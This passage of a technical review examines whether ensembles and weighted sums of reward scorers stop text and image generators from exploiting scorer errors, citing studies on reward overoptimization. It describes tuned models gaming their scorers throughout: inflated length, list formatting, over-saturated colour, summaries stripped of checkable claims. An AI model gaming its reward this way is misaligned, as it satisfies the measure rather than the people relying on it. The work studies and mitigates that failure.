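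The formula assumes that all scorers are equally accurate. If two scorers have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain mean has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better scorer alone.

Several papers have applied this formula, which survey statisticians know as Kish's design effect, to panels of language models that judge text, and found that the panels were worth far fewer independent votes than they had judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes, although it beat each of its members. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation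 of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

These are correlations between *errors*, so estimating them requires human judgements or some other reference to compare the scores with. Agreement between scorers is a different quantity, since two perfect scorers would agree on every image and have no errors to correlate. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 between judges on different datasets, and derives limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. It appears to use correlations between scores, in which case some of the redundancy it measures comes from judges agreeing because they are right.

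### What disagreement can reveal

When ρ is positive, each e_k splits into a part m that all scorers have in common, with variance ρs², and a part u_k that belongs to scorer k alone, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Subtracting the mean score from scorer k's score gives

r_k − mean = u_k − (mean of the u's)

The quality q, the bias b and the common part m cancel in the differences between scores. An uncertainty penalty uses only these differences, so it responds to the errors that scorers make separately but not to the ones they share. On average, the variance of the scores within the ensemble is (1 − ρ)s²(K − 1)/K.

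Scorers that agree more closely can have a less reliable mean if their errors are more correlated. For four scorers, each with error variance s² = 1, a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their errors gives the mean an error variance of 0.4, and the variance among the scores averages 0.6. If ρ is 0.7, the error variance of the mean rises to 0.775, while the average variance among the scores falls to 0.225.

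The cautious rules can't help when the scorers share an error, which is why all of those rules ranked the glossy image above the natural one in the earlier example. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, for language models, that a shared error moves the ensemble's mean without creating any disagreement. It adds that selecting by disagreement may still improve calibration, or require fewer labels, without reducing the error that a generator exploits.

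Some estimates of uncertainty don't rely on disagreement. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* takes h, the list of numbers in the scorer's last layer before it outputs a score, and computes

uncertainty = c · √( hᵀ M⁻¹ h )

where M sums up the same layer's values over all the training examples and c is a constant. The result is small for an output that resembles the training data and large for an unfamiliar one, so it could flag a strange output that a whole ensemble overrates. But it would miss a bias that the training data itself contains. If annotators preferred glossy images in hundreds of thousands of comparisons, glossy images are familiar. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for scorers that output a distribution over scores instead of a single number. HPSv3, which estimates its own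 uncertainty, is a step in that direction for images.

### Why tuning finds the errors

On a typical image from the base model, the errors e_k are as likely to be positive as negative, but tuning changes which images are typical. Suppose that, over the base model's images, quality and the ensemble's error (the error of the mean score, ignoring shared bias) are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ² and v. The exact solution for KL-penalised tuning multiplies each image's probability by exp(score/β), which raises the average quality by σ²/β and the average error by v/β. The errors averaged zero before tuning, but afterwards they add to the reward on almost every batch.

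At a fixed β the quality gain doesn't depend on v at all. The error inflates the score and pushes the generator further from the base model for nothing. A fairer comparison therefore fixes the KL divergence from the base model at some value D, which gives

quality gain = σ √(2D) · √( σ² / (σ² + v) )

With σ² = s² = 1, one scorer achieves 71% of what a perfect scorer would. Four scorers achieve 75% if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.7, 85% if it is 0.2, and 89% if their errors are independent. An ensemble therefore helps only modestly when the errors are highly correlated.

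In this version of the model, quality never falls, however hard one tunes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a similar result but note that it is incomplete, because quality did fall in their experiments. They attribute the fall to errors that grow as outputs move away from the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a scorer may learn to reward length without limit, and tuning will then produce answers far longer than any it was trained on. In terms of the model, s² and b both depend on x and are largest on the unfamiliar outputs towards which tuning moves the generator. A small average error on held-out test images is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will stay accurate during tuning.

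On images unlike the scorers' training data, an ensemble helps more than you would expect from the percentages, provided that its members extrapolate differently. Their scores then disagree, and a cautious rule withholds the reward when they do. If they all extrapolate the same way, the ensemble doesn't help.

### The first tests, in language models

Researchers first measured all this on text. Paying people to judge every output of every tuned model would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues had a scorer with six billion parameters stand in for the humans. This "gold" scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against one small scorer at a time, either with PPO (a policy-gradient method) or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.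 With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d ( a − c·d )

PPO: d ( a − c·log d )

The first term is the square-root gain from the model above, and the second is the decline. Larger scorers had a smaller c under both methods, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence; it worked like stopping early. They used no ensembles, and they warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because scorers are substantially correlated.

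A recent follow-up bears on how much an ensemble can add. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number M of comparisons used to train the scorer. In a simplified setting they prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( D, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the square root of log M closely. The bound holds however one turns the comparisons into a scorer, so it also covers an ensemble trained on those comparisons. Such an ensemble can make better use of the data but can't exceed the ceiling. Scorers trained on different data can, though the logarithm makes progress slow: with p near 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about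 9%.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the gold-scorer set-up. They tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against five small scorers, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and used a 7-billion-parameter scorer as the gold standard. In one condition they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, the ensembles ended about 30% higher on the gold score than single scorers with clean labels, and 70% to 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline with the worst-case reward or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

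The decline was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, removed it with no visible loss of performance, whereas a single scorer needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five scores. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when they tuned on the mean, but by only about 20% when they penalised the variance. Tuning on the mean evidently led to answers that one scorer or another overrated, and an uncertainty penalty can catch this kind of exploit.

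Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. For each of three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually accurate news summaries), they then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 scorers per task and size. This let them build one ensemble whose members differed in pretraining and another whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

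All 25 scorers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged under optimisation. On the Reddit task, each of the largest scorers picked the best of 64 summaries and rated its pick 2.21 points better than a random summary. Scorers from the same pretraining run put the gain at 1.96, and scorers from other runs put it at 1.68. The overestimate measured by scorers from the same run was therefore only about half of that measured by scorers from other runs.

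The pretraining ensemble accordingly did best. When a single scorer chose the summary, a separate, larger scorer preferred it to the untuned model's in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% when the fine-tuning ensemble chose by average score, and to 90.0% when the pretraining ensemble did. The pretraining ensemble's lead widened under PPO. With 770-million-parameter scorers, loosening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered quality for single scorers (1.51 to 1.43) and the averaged fine-tuning ensemble (1.66 to 1.56), but raised it for the pretraining ensemble (1.85 to 2.04). With the smallest scorers, the same change lowered quality even for the pretraining ensemble, from −0.34 to −0.82. Averaging the scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

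Some exploits survived every ensemble. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about half of all answers after tuning on the pretraining ensemble. Annotators had not favored lists, so most of the scorers must have picked up this bias in some other way. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied far more of the original post. News summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a summary that makes few claims is seldom wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

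Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to build a diverse ensemble without several pretraining runs. They added five small adapters to one frozen scorer, along with a training term that encourages the adapters to be linearly independent. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the averaged ensemble predicted 72.0% of human preferences, against 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned scorer. On summaries, tuning on the diverse ensemble's mean score still made the gold score fall after a point. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores stopped the fall but also lowered the ensemble's own score. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty can discourage good outputs that are merely unusual.

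| Study | How the scorers differ | Source of the training labels | Tuning on the mean | Cautious rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | fine-tuning seed | larger scorer, with 25% flipped in one condition | declined under best-of-n with noisy labels | no decline under best-of-n; needed a small KL penalty under PPO |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed | people | usually at or near the best, but some exploits survived | close to the mean |
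| Zhai and colleagues | adapters pushed apart in training | larger scorer for summaries, people for dialogue | declined on summaries | no decline on summaries |

Much of the difference comes from the labels. When the gold scorer both produces the training labels and grades the result, a taste that the small scorers copy from it can't count as an error. Only the small scorers' own errors remain, and random label flips don't push all the scorers in the same direction. Averaging and variance penalties are well suited to errors of that kind. Zhai and colleagues also used gold labels to test the variance penalty. Human labels, by contrast, reflect people's real tastes, which an ensemble trained on them will share. The choice of judge also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they replaced their larger scorer, trained on the same preferences, with a separate language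 model that had not been trained on them.

The amount of noise probably explains why the studies disagree about the mean. Flipping a quarter of the labels makes individual scorers erratic, which favours cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that, on summaries, cautious rules did slightly better only with their smaller, less accurate scorers.

### What carries over to image scorers

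The algebra does not depend on the output being text, so it also applies to image scorers, as does the argument that tuning exploits scoring errors. The assumptions about scorers hold less well for images.

The language-model ensembles contained near-copies that differed by a seed or an adapter. An image ensemble usually combines existing scorers that differ in their training data and often in their backbone, as PickScore and ImageReward do. If changing only the pretraining seed helps, changing the data and the backbone should help more and give a lower ρ. The text judges are a reason for caution, since a correlation of 0.34 across model families still limits a panel to the equivalent of about three independent judges. Several image scorers also share CLIP as a backbone. A later section covers measurements of how much image scorers agree.

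A second assumption, that every scorer estimates the same q, is false for scorers with different targets, such as the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore. The equation then needs a separate q_k for each scorer, and the variance of the scores reflects both error and real differences between the targets. This affects how to interpret the experiments on uncertainty penalties in image tuning.

Even scorers with the same target need more than a common scale to be comparable. The usual training loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so each scorer can have its own offset for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless, because whichever scorer has a low offset for a prompt will supply the minimum. They trained their scorers to keep the sum of the scores in each pair close to zero. Developers who use other people's image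 scorers can't retrain them so easily, but they can remove the offsets by standardising the scores separately for each prompt. Standardising once over a whole reference set doesn't remove them.

The optimisers used for text and images also differ. PPO and best-of-n can exploit an error only after sampling an output that has it. Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT follow the scorers' gradients, so they can move directly towards an error that sampling might take very long to find. Ensembles may therefore be less effective at preventing reward hacking with images than they were with text, particularly when the scorers share a backbone and so may have similar gradients.

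None of this protects variety, which a generator can lose even when its scorer is perfect. In the dialogue experiment, the bias towards lists was both an exploit of the scorers and a loss of variety, since it gave half of all answers the same format.

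## Does training on a weighted sum of scorers stop the exploitation?

A weighted sum discourages an exploit only if the other scorers' weighted scores drop enough on the exploiting images to cancel the exploited scorer's weighted gain. That depends on the weights and on whether any other scorer responds to the flaw.

### An early three-scorer recipe

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a reward whose weights they took from Clark and colleagues' work on DRaFT:

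R = 10 · PickScore + 2 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · aesthetic score

PickScore is on its smaller scale here, with typical values near 0.21 instead of 21. PRDP needs the scores but no gradients from the scorers. It generates several images for a prompt and trains the generator so that, for any two of them, a and b,

log( p(a)/p_base(a) ) − log( p(b)/p_base(b) ) = ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β

The exact solution for KL-penalised tuning satisfies this equation for every pair, because the constant Z drops out of the difference.

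The weights give the three scorers unequal shares of the total. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set, the untuned generator averaged 0.208 on PickScore, 0.267 on HPSv2 and about 5.5 on the aesthetic predictor, so the weighted terms were 2.08, 0.53 and 0.27. But only differences in score affect training, so each scorer's influence depends on how far tuning can raise its score. In small runs on 45 animal prompts, tuning on one scorer at a time raised PickScore by 0.052, HPSv2 by 0.062 and, in a longer run, the aesthetic score by 4.2. In an unweighted sum, the aesthetic predictor could therefore contribute 70 to 80 times as much as either of the others. With the weights, the possible gains are about 0.52 for PickScore, 0.12 for HPSv2 and 0.21 for the aesthetic predictor, which still favours PickScore but brings the scorers within a factor of about four of one another.

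Figures in the supplement to *PRDP* show what a weighted sum would protect against. Deng and colleagues tuned on the aesthetic predictor alone, which ignores the prompt, and also recorded PickScore and HPSv2. Under DDPO, which has no KL penalty, the generator ended up making similar pictures for "cat", "butterfly" and "frog". The same happened under PRDP with a weak penalty, but with a strong one the generator followed the prompt. The last column of the table applies the three weights to those results.

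| Generator, tuned on the aesthetic score only | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv2 | Change in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2155 | 0.2836 | |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.1989 | 0.2629 | −0.01 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2038 | 0.2647 | +0.06 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2199 | 0.2794 | +0.19 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2212 | 0.2841 | +0.16 |

DDPO's pictures gain 0.20 from the aesthetic term and lose 0.21 on the other two, so the three-scorer sum would not have rewarded that exploit. The sum would still have been higher for the generator tuned with β = 1, whose HPSv2 score is below the base model's, than for the one tuned with β = 10, which lost nothing on either non-aesthetic scorer. The last row also shows that a strong enough KL penalty prevented this exploit with only one scorer in the reward.

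For the run that used the sum, Deng and colleagues report only the combined reward. It rose from 2.888 to 3.208 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and by 0.23 to 0.39 on four other sets of prompts that the generator had not seen in training. PickScore could account for most of that rise, since it alone had gained 0.026 in a separate large run, which is worth 0.26 under these weights. The result shows that training can raise a weighted sum on a large prompt set, but testing for hacking would require a scorer outside the sum or human judges.

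### A preference scorer plus an object detector

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, comparing a sum of scorers with the individual scorers in it. They tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator that builds an image from discrete visual tokens one at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. Reinforcement learning applies to it directly, by raising the probability of token sequences that score well.

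Hong and colleagues used three scorers. HPS (version 2) is the measure of taste. Grounding DINO, a detector that locates objects named in a text, is used to reward images that contain what the prompt asked for. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They tuned on each scorer alone and on HPS and Grounding DINO together, for about 3,000 steps, and tracked eight scores during training.

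Tuning on one scorer mostly raised scores of the same kind. Tuning on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Tuning on the detector or on ORM raised those two scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of fit to the prompt) showed no steady rise in any run. The PickScore result is the most informative, because PickScore and HPS are both meant to predict which image people prefer, so a real improvement in the images' appeal should have raised both. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The combined run was steadier, with moderate gains on both of its scorers.

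The generated images explain some of this. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and then to unrealistic, over-saturated colour, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with one central object. The combined run still produced over-saturated images, which Hong and colleagues attribute to training that remained biased towards gains on HPS. The detector did not counteract this because its score for an object such as a tennis racket stays the same when the colours are garish.

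Hong and colleagues evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark separate from the training rewards, whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with what the prompt implies, realism and aesthetics, which have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the total. The researchers tested Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters. They also included the earlier method T2I-R1, whose reward combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. The last two columns show the results of adding another scorer, ArtifactReward.

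| Scorers used in tuning | 1B, total | 7B, total | 7B, realism | 7B, total with ArtifactReward | 7B, realism with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.547 | | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.475 | 0.488 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.512 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.523 | 0.647 |
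| T2I-R1's four scorers | 0.392 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.645 |

On the larger model, tuning on HPS alone lowered the total from 0.469 to 0.451. It raised the aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653, but realism fell by more than 0.07. Tuning on the detector alone also lowered realism somewhat. Tuning on both raised the total to 0.516, beat either scorer alone on all three grades, and raised realism above the base model's. This is good evidence for summing, since each scorer alone had lowered realism. One would expect this result if the two scorers err in different directions.

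Adding more scorers brought little. T2I-R1's four scorers did no better than the pair on the larger model and slightly better on the smaller one. (The comparison isn't clean, because T2I-R1 is a whole training method as well as a set of scorers.)

### A flaw that none of the scorers measures

All of Hong and colleagues' runs produced images with artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why no scorer prevented this, they collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had judged one free of artifacts and the other not. A scorer gets one point for preferring the clean image and half a point for a tie. The final column leaves out ties and is calculated from their counts.

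| Scorer | Prefers clean image | Tie | Prefers flawed image | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
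| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With 202 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than chance by more than two standard errors, so they tend to score the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM give both images the same score in roughly 70% of the pairs, but they are right about three times out of four on the rest.

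These counts show that the weighted sum could do little to discourage distortion here. Suppose the detector overrules HPS whenever it scores the two images in a pair differently. It would settle 59 pairs, 46 of them correctly, and HPS would decide the other 143 at slightly better than chance. The sum would then score the clean image higher in about 60% of the pairs. This is a weak signal, and a generator can raise its reward far more by increasing the two scores in other ways.

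ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It consists of an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, and a carefully worded question. They began by asking whether the image contains artifacts that look unrealistic. An automatic procedure then collected the images on which the model answered wrongly, had a language model work out why and reword the question, and kept the wordings that fitted the human labels best. The final version tells the model to look for blending errors, odd lighting and misplaced objects and to disregard deliberate artistic style. The reward is

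R = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. About 200 labelled examples were enough. Hong and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may overstate how well it does on new images.

Adding ArtifactReward to the reward raised the WISE total in every run. Realism changed the most. For the seven-billion-parameter model tuned on HPS, it rose from 0.475 to 0.661, while the aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. HPS with ArtifactReward also beat HPS with Grounding DINO on realism by about 0.09. Both rewards have two scorers, so the difference comes from what the second one measures.

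Results on two other benchmarks were mixed. On EvalAlign, which measures how faithful an image is to reality, tuning the smaller model on HPS and Grounding DINO raised its score only from 0.764 to 0.784, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.876. On LMM4LMM, which measures perceived quality and fit to the prompt, adding ArtifactReward to the same pair made almost no difference for the larger model (1.0156 without it, 1.0152 with it). All three benchmarks use models as graders, and these may share biases with the scorers.

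### Balancing the scorers during training

Zhao and colleagues argue that summing the scores wastes information. Their gradient-balancing method, MARBLE, tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and an OCR check. Many generated images are informative for only one or two of these scorers, and Zhao and colleagues call them specialist samples. For example, a picture of a cat is uninformative for the OCR check, and an image that spells a requested word correctly may look ordinary otherwise.

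For example, suppose only one image in a group generated for the same prompt gets the spelling right. Its advantage is +2.0 on the OCR check and −0.5 on each of the other four scorers. The average is zero, so training moves the generator neither towards the correctly spelled image nor away from it.

MARBLE first computes a separate advantage A_k for each scorer, standardised prompt by prompt. It then uses the DiffusionNFT loss once for each scorer:

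loss_k = r_k · L⁺ + (1 − r_k) · L⁻, where r_k = 1/2 + A_k/10

L⁺ is small when the generator's predictions have moved towards the image and L⁻ is small when they have moved away from it. An advantage of zero weights the two equally. Differentiating each loss gives one gradient g_k per scorer, which MARBLE scales to unit length, written ĝ_k. It then looks for the mixture of these gradients with the smallest length:

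minimise ‖ α_1 ĝ_1 + … + α_K ĝ_K ‖² with all α_k ≥ 0 and adding up to 1

Call the result d. If d is the shortest mixture, moving a little from d towards any ĝ_k can't make it shorter, so d · (ĝ_k − d) ≥ 0 and therefore d · ĝ_k ≥ ‖d‖² for every scorer. A small enough step along d then improves all K objectives, unless the gradients cancel and d is zero. MARBLE rescales d to the average length of the original gradients and keeps the KL penalty out of the balancing by adding it as a separate term.

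The shortcut that brings MARBLE close to the speed of a plain sum also reveals what the method is. Because r_k is a linear function of A_k, and L⁺ and L⁻ don't depend on the advantage, the mixture of losses equals a single loss:

Σ_k α_k loss(A_k) = loss( Σ_k α_k A_k )

MARBLE recomputes the weights α_k only every tenth step, smooths them (70% old value, 30% new) and in between trains on the single combined advantage. So for nine steps out of ten it still tunes on a weighted sum, though it standardises the scores first and adjusts the weights during training. The spelling example still averages to zero if all five weights are 0.2, but comes out at +0.25 if the OCR check has a weight of 0.3 and the others 0.175 each.

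The rule for adjusting the scorers' weights in effect counts redundant scorers as one, a useful property that Zhao and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose that PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore all pull in the same direction, while the OCR check and GenEval each pull at right angles to all the others. The shortest mixture gives each direction a third of the weight, so the first three scorers share one third, whereas equal weights would give them three fifths. In training, the weight on GenEval often rose to about 0.3 and the weight on HPSv2 mostly stayed below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues think this reflects how hard each score is to improve, but redundancy would produce the same pattern.

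*GD2PO*, a method for language models, handles the same cancellation in the opposite way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, point out that advantages with opposite signs cancel even when each score is standardised first. They therefore discard outputs on which the scorers disagree, either whenever two signs differ or when the ratio

| Σ_k w_k A_k | / Σ_k | w_k A_k |

is too low. They report better results than competing methods on tool use and on combining helpfulness with safety. The correctly spelled image has a ratio of zero, so this filter would throw it away. With five unrelated scorers, the strict version would keep only about one image in 16. Filtering of this kind suits scorers that should agree, and would remove most of what a specialist such as an OCR check has to teach.

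### How much does the balancing contribute?

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results. The base model uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt during sampling. The sequential generator was tuned on the scorers in stages, following a hand-made schedule that has to return to earlier scorers because the generator forgets them. The last three columns come from an ablation study that used a separate run of the full method.

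| Score | Base model | Sequential | Weighted sum | MARBLE | MARBLE, ablation run | All weights fixed at 0.2 | Weights recomputed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| OCR | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.80 | 21.53 | 22.83 | 22.62 | 22.64 | 21.32 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.267 | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.272 | 0.267 |
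| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.301 |
| Aesthetic | 5.36 | 6.01 | 6.15 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.55 | 5.89 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.16 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.03 | 3.49 | 3.04 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.04 |

Training on the plain sum produced large gains on GenEval and OCR but left PickScore and CLIPScore below the base model, although both were in the reward. A sum allows this because gains on some scorers can offset losses on others. Doubling the weights on OCR and GenEval did not help. PickScore fell further, to 21.06, and GenEval was 0.90.

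MARBLE avoided the trade-off, but the results with fixed weights suggest that its balancing was only partly responsible. The fixed-weight variant standardises each score separately and gives all five the same weight throughout. It achieved all of MARBLE's gain over the plain sum on PickScore, 93% on UnifiedReward, 91% on the aesthetic score, 84% on HPSv2.1 and 81% on ImageReward. It achieved only about a third of the gain on CLIPScore and did worse than the plain sum on GenEval and OCR. Separate standardising therefore seems to account for most of the gain on scores of general quality, while the changing weights help the specialist scores. That fits the redundancy argument, since equal weights let the general scores outweigh the specialist ones.

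The version closest to the theory, which recomputes the weights from fresh gradients at every step, did poorly, with general scores close to the plain sum's. Zhao and colleagues blame noise in weights estimated from one small batch. They also saw visual artifacts late in training, even as the average scores rose. They got their best results by finishing with a short stage of equal weights. The guarantee that every score improves holds for one small step on one batch, and it evidently doesn't ensure a good generator after a full run.

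Their direct evidence that sums work against some scorers is also thin. They measured the cosine between the training update and each scorer's own gradient, where a negative value means the update makes that score worse. The sum's update had at least one negative cosine in four of the five batches (80%), and MARBLE's had none in any batch. With so few batches, the true rate for the sum could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The sum's update also had a slightly higher average cosine over the five scorers than MARBLE's (0.46 against 0.40).

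MARBLE needs no hand-picked weights, but other settings still have to be chosen. With the smoothing factor at 0.1 instead of 0.7, GenEval fell to 0.86, OCR to 0.80 and PickScore to 21.52, about its value under the plain sum. Refreshing the weights every 20 steps instead of every ten lowered PickScore to 21.97. Zhao and colleagues tried five smoothing factors and three intervals, so tuning these settings partly replaces tuning the weights.

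The paper counts HPSv2.1 among its four held-out scorers, but HPSv2.1 is a poor check on whether the gains are genuine. The training reward included HPSv2, which has the same CLIP backbone and was trained on an earlier version of the same data. On the other three scorers (the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), MARBLE beats the plain sum by a wide margin. Its lead over sequential tuning is 0.04 on ImageReward and 0.03 on UnifiedReward, while its own two runs differ by 0.07 on UnifiedReward. Only the aesthetic score clearly separates MARBLE from sequential tuning.

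The human ratings favour MARBLE more strongly. Twenty people rated 30 images from each of three generators on a scale from 1 to 5. For image quality, the weighted sum averaged 2.79, sequential tuning 3.58 and MARBLE 4.41. For fit to the prompt, the averages were 3.60, 4.26 and 4.63, in the same order. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. More importantly for hacking, the raters saw no images from the base model, so the ratings don't show whether the weighted sum made the pictures worse than before tuning.

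After tuning, HPSv2.1 had a correlation of 0.66 with the same human ratings of image quality, compared with 0.36 for the aesthetic score, 0.17 for PickScore and 0.00 for CLIPScore. Part of the 0.66 comes from pooling the three generators, which HPSv2.1 happens to rank in the same order as people did. Even so, HPS still predicted the ratings here, whereas it no longer did after Janus-Pro was tuned on HPS alone.

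### Majority votes instead of sums

Tamboli and colleagues compared their voting rule with sums. They relabelled the image pairs in the Pick-a-Pic dataset with four scorers (HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor) and ran DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps. For each test prompt, they generated five images per model and compared each model's best score. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the tuned model beat the untuned one.

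| Source of the preference labels | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (ordinary diffusion DPO) | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| HPS only | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor only | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| A scorer picked at random each step | 83.8 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 38.0 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
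| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

The model tuned on HPS alone lost to the untuned model on aesthetics for 85% of prompts, and every combination of scorers reduced that deficit. Tuning on the raw sum gave much the same results as tuning on the aesthetic predictor alone, apart from a better result on HPS, as expected when the scorer with the widest spread dominates. Standardising the scores brought the HPS result almost level with the vote's and closed much of the gap on the aesthetic score. As in Zhao and colleagues' ablation, standardising helped least on CLIPScore, where the vote won easily.

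The vote's lead is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the four scorers that labelled the training pairs also judged the results, so these win rates can't reveal a bias that the scorers share or an exploit of any of them. Win rates also don't measure the size of a win. Second, the method resets its reference model during training, and a separate ablation shows that the resets matter a great deal. Voting with a fixed reference won on HPS for 63.0% of prompts and on PickScore for 47.1%, below ordinary diffusion DPO on both. Resetting the reference with a single scorer gave 82.5% and 46.1%. Only the two together produced the figures in the last row. Since resetting loosens the tie to the original base model, some of the improvement may come from tuning harder.

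The single-scorer baselines also look weak. The model trained on PickScore labels beat the untuned one on PickScore for only 43.8% of prompts, so training failed to improve even the score it targeted. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the model trained on the scorers' vote beat the untuned one on HPS for 98% of Pick-a-Pic prompts but on aesthetics for only 44%, even though the aesthetics scorer had a full vote.

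### When adding a scorer helps

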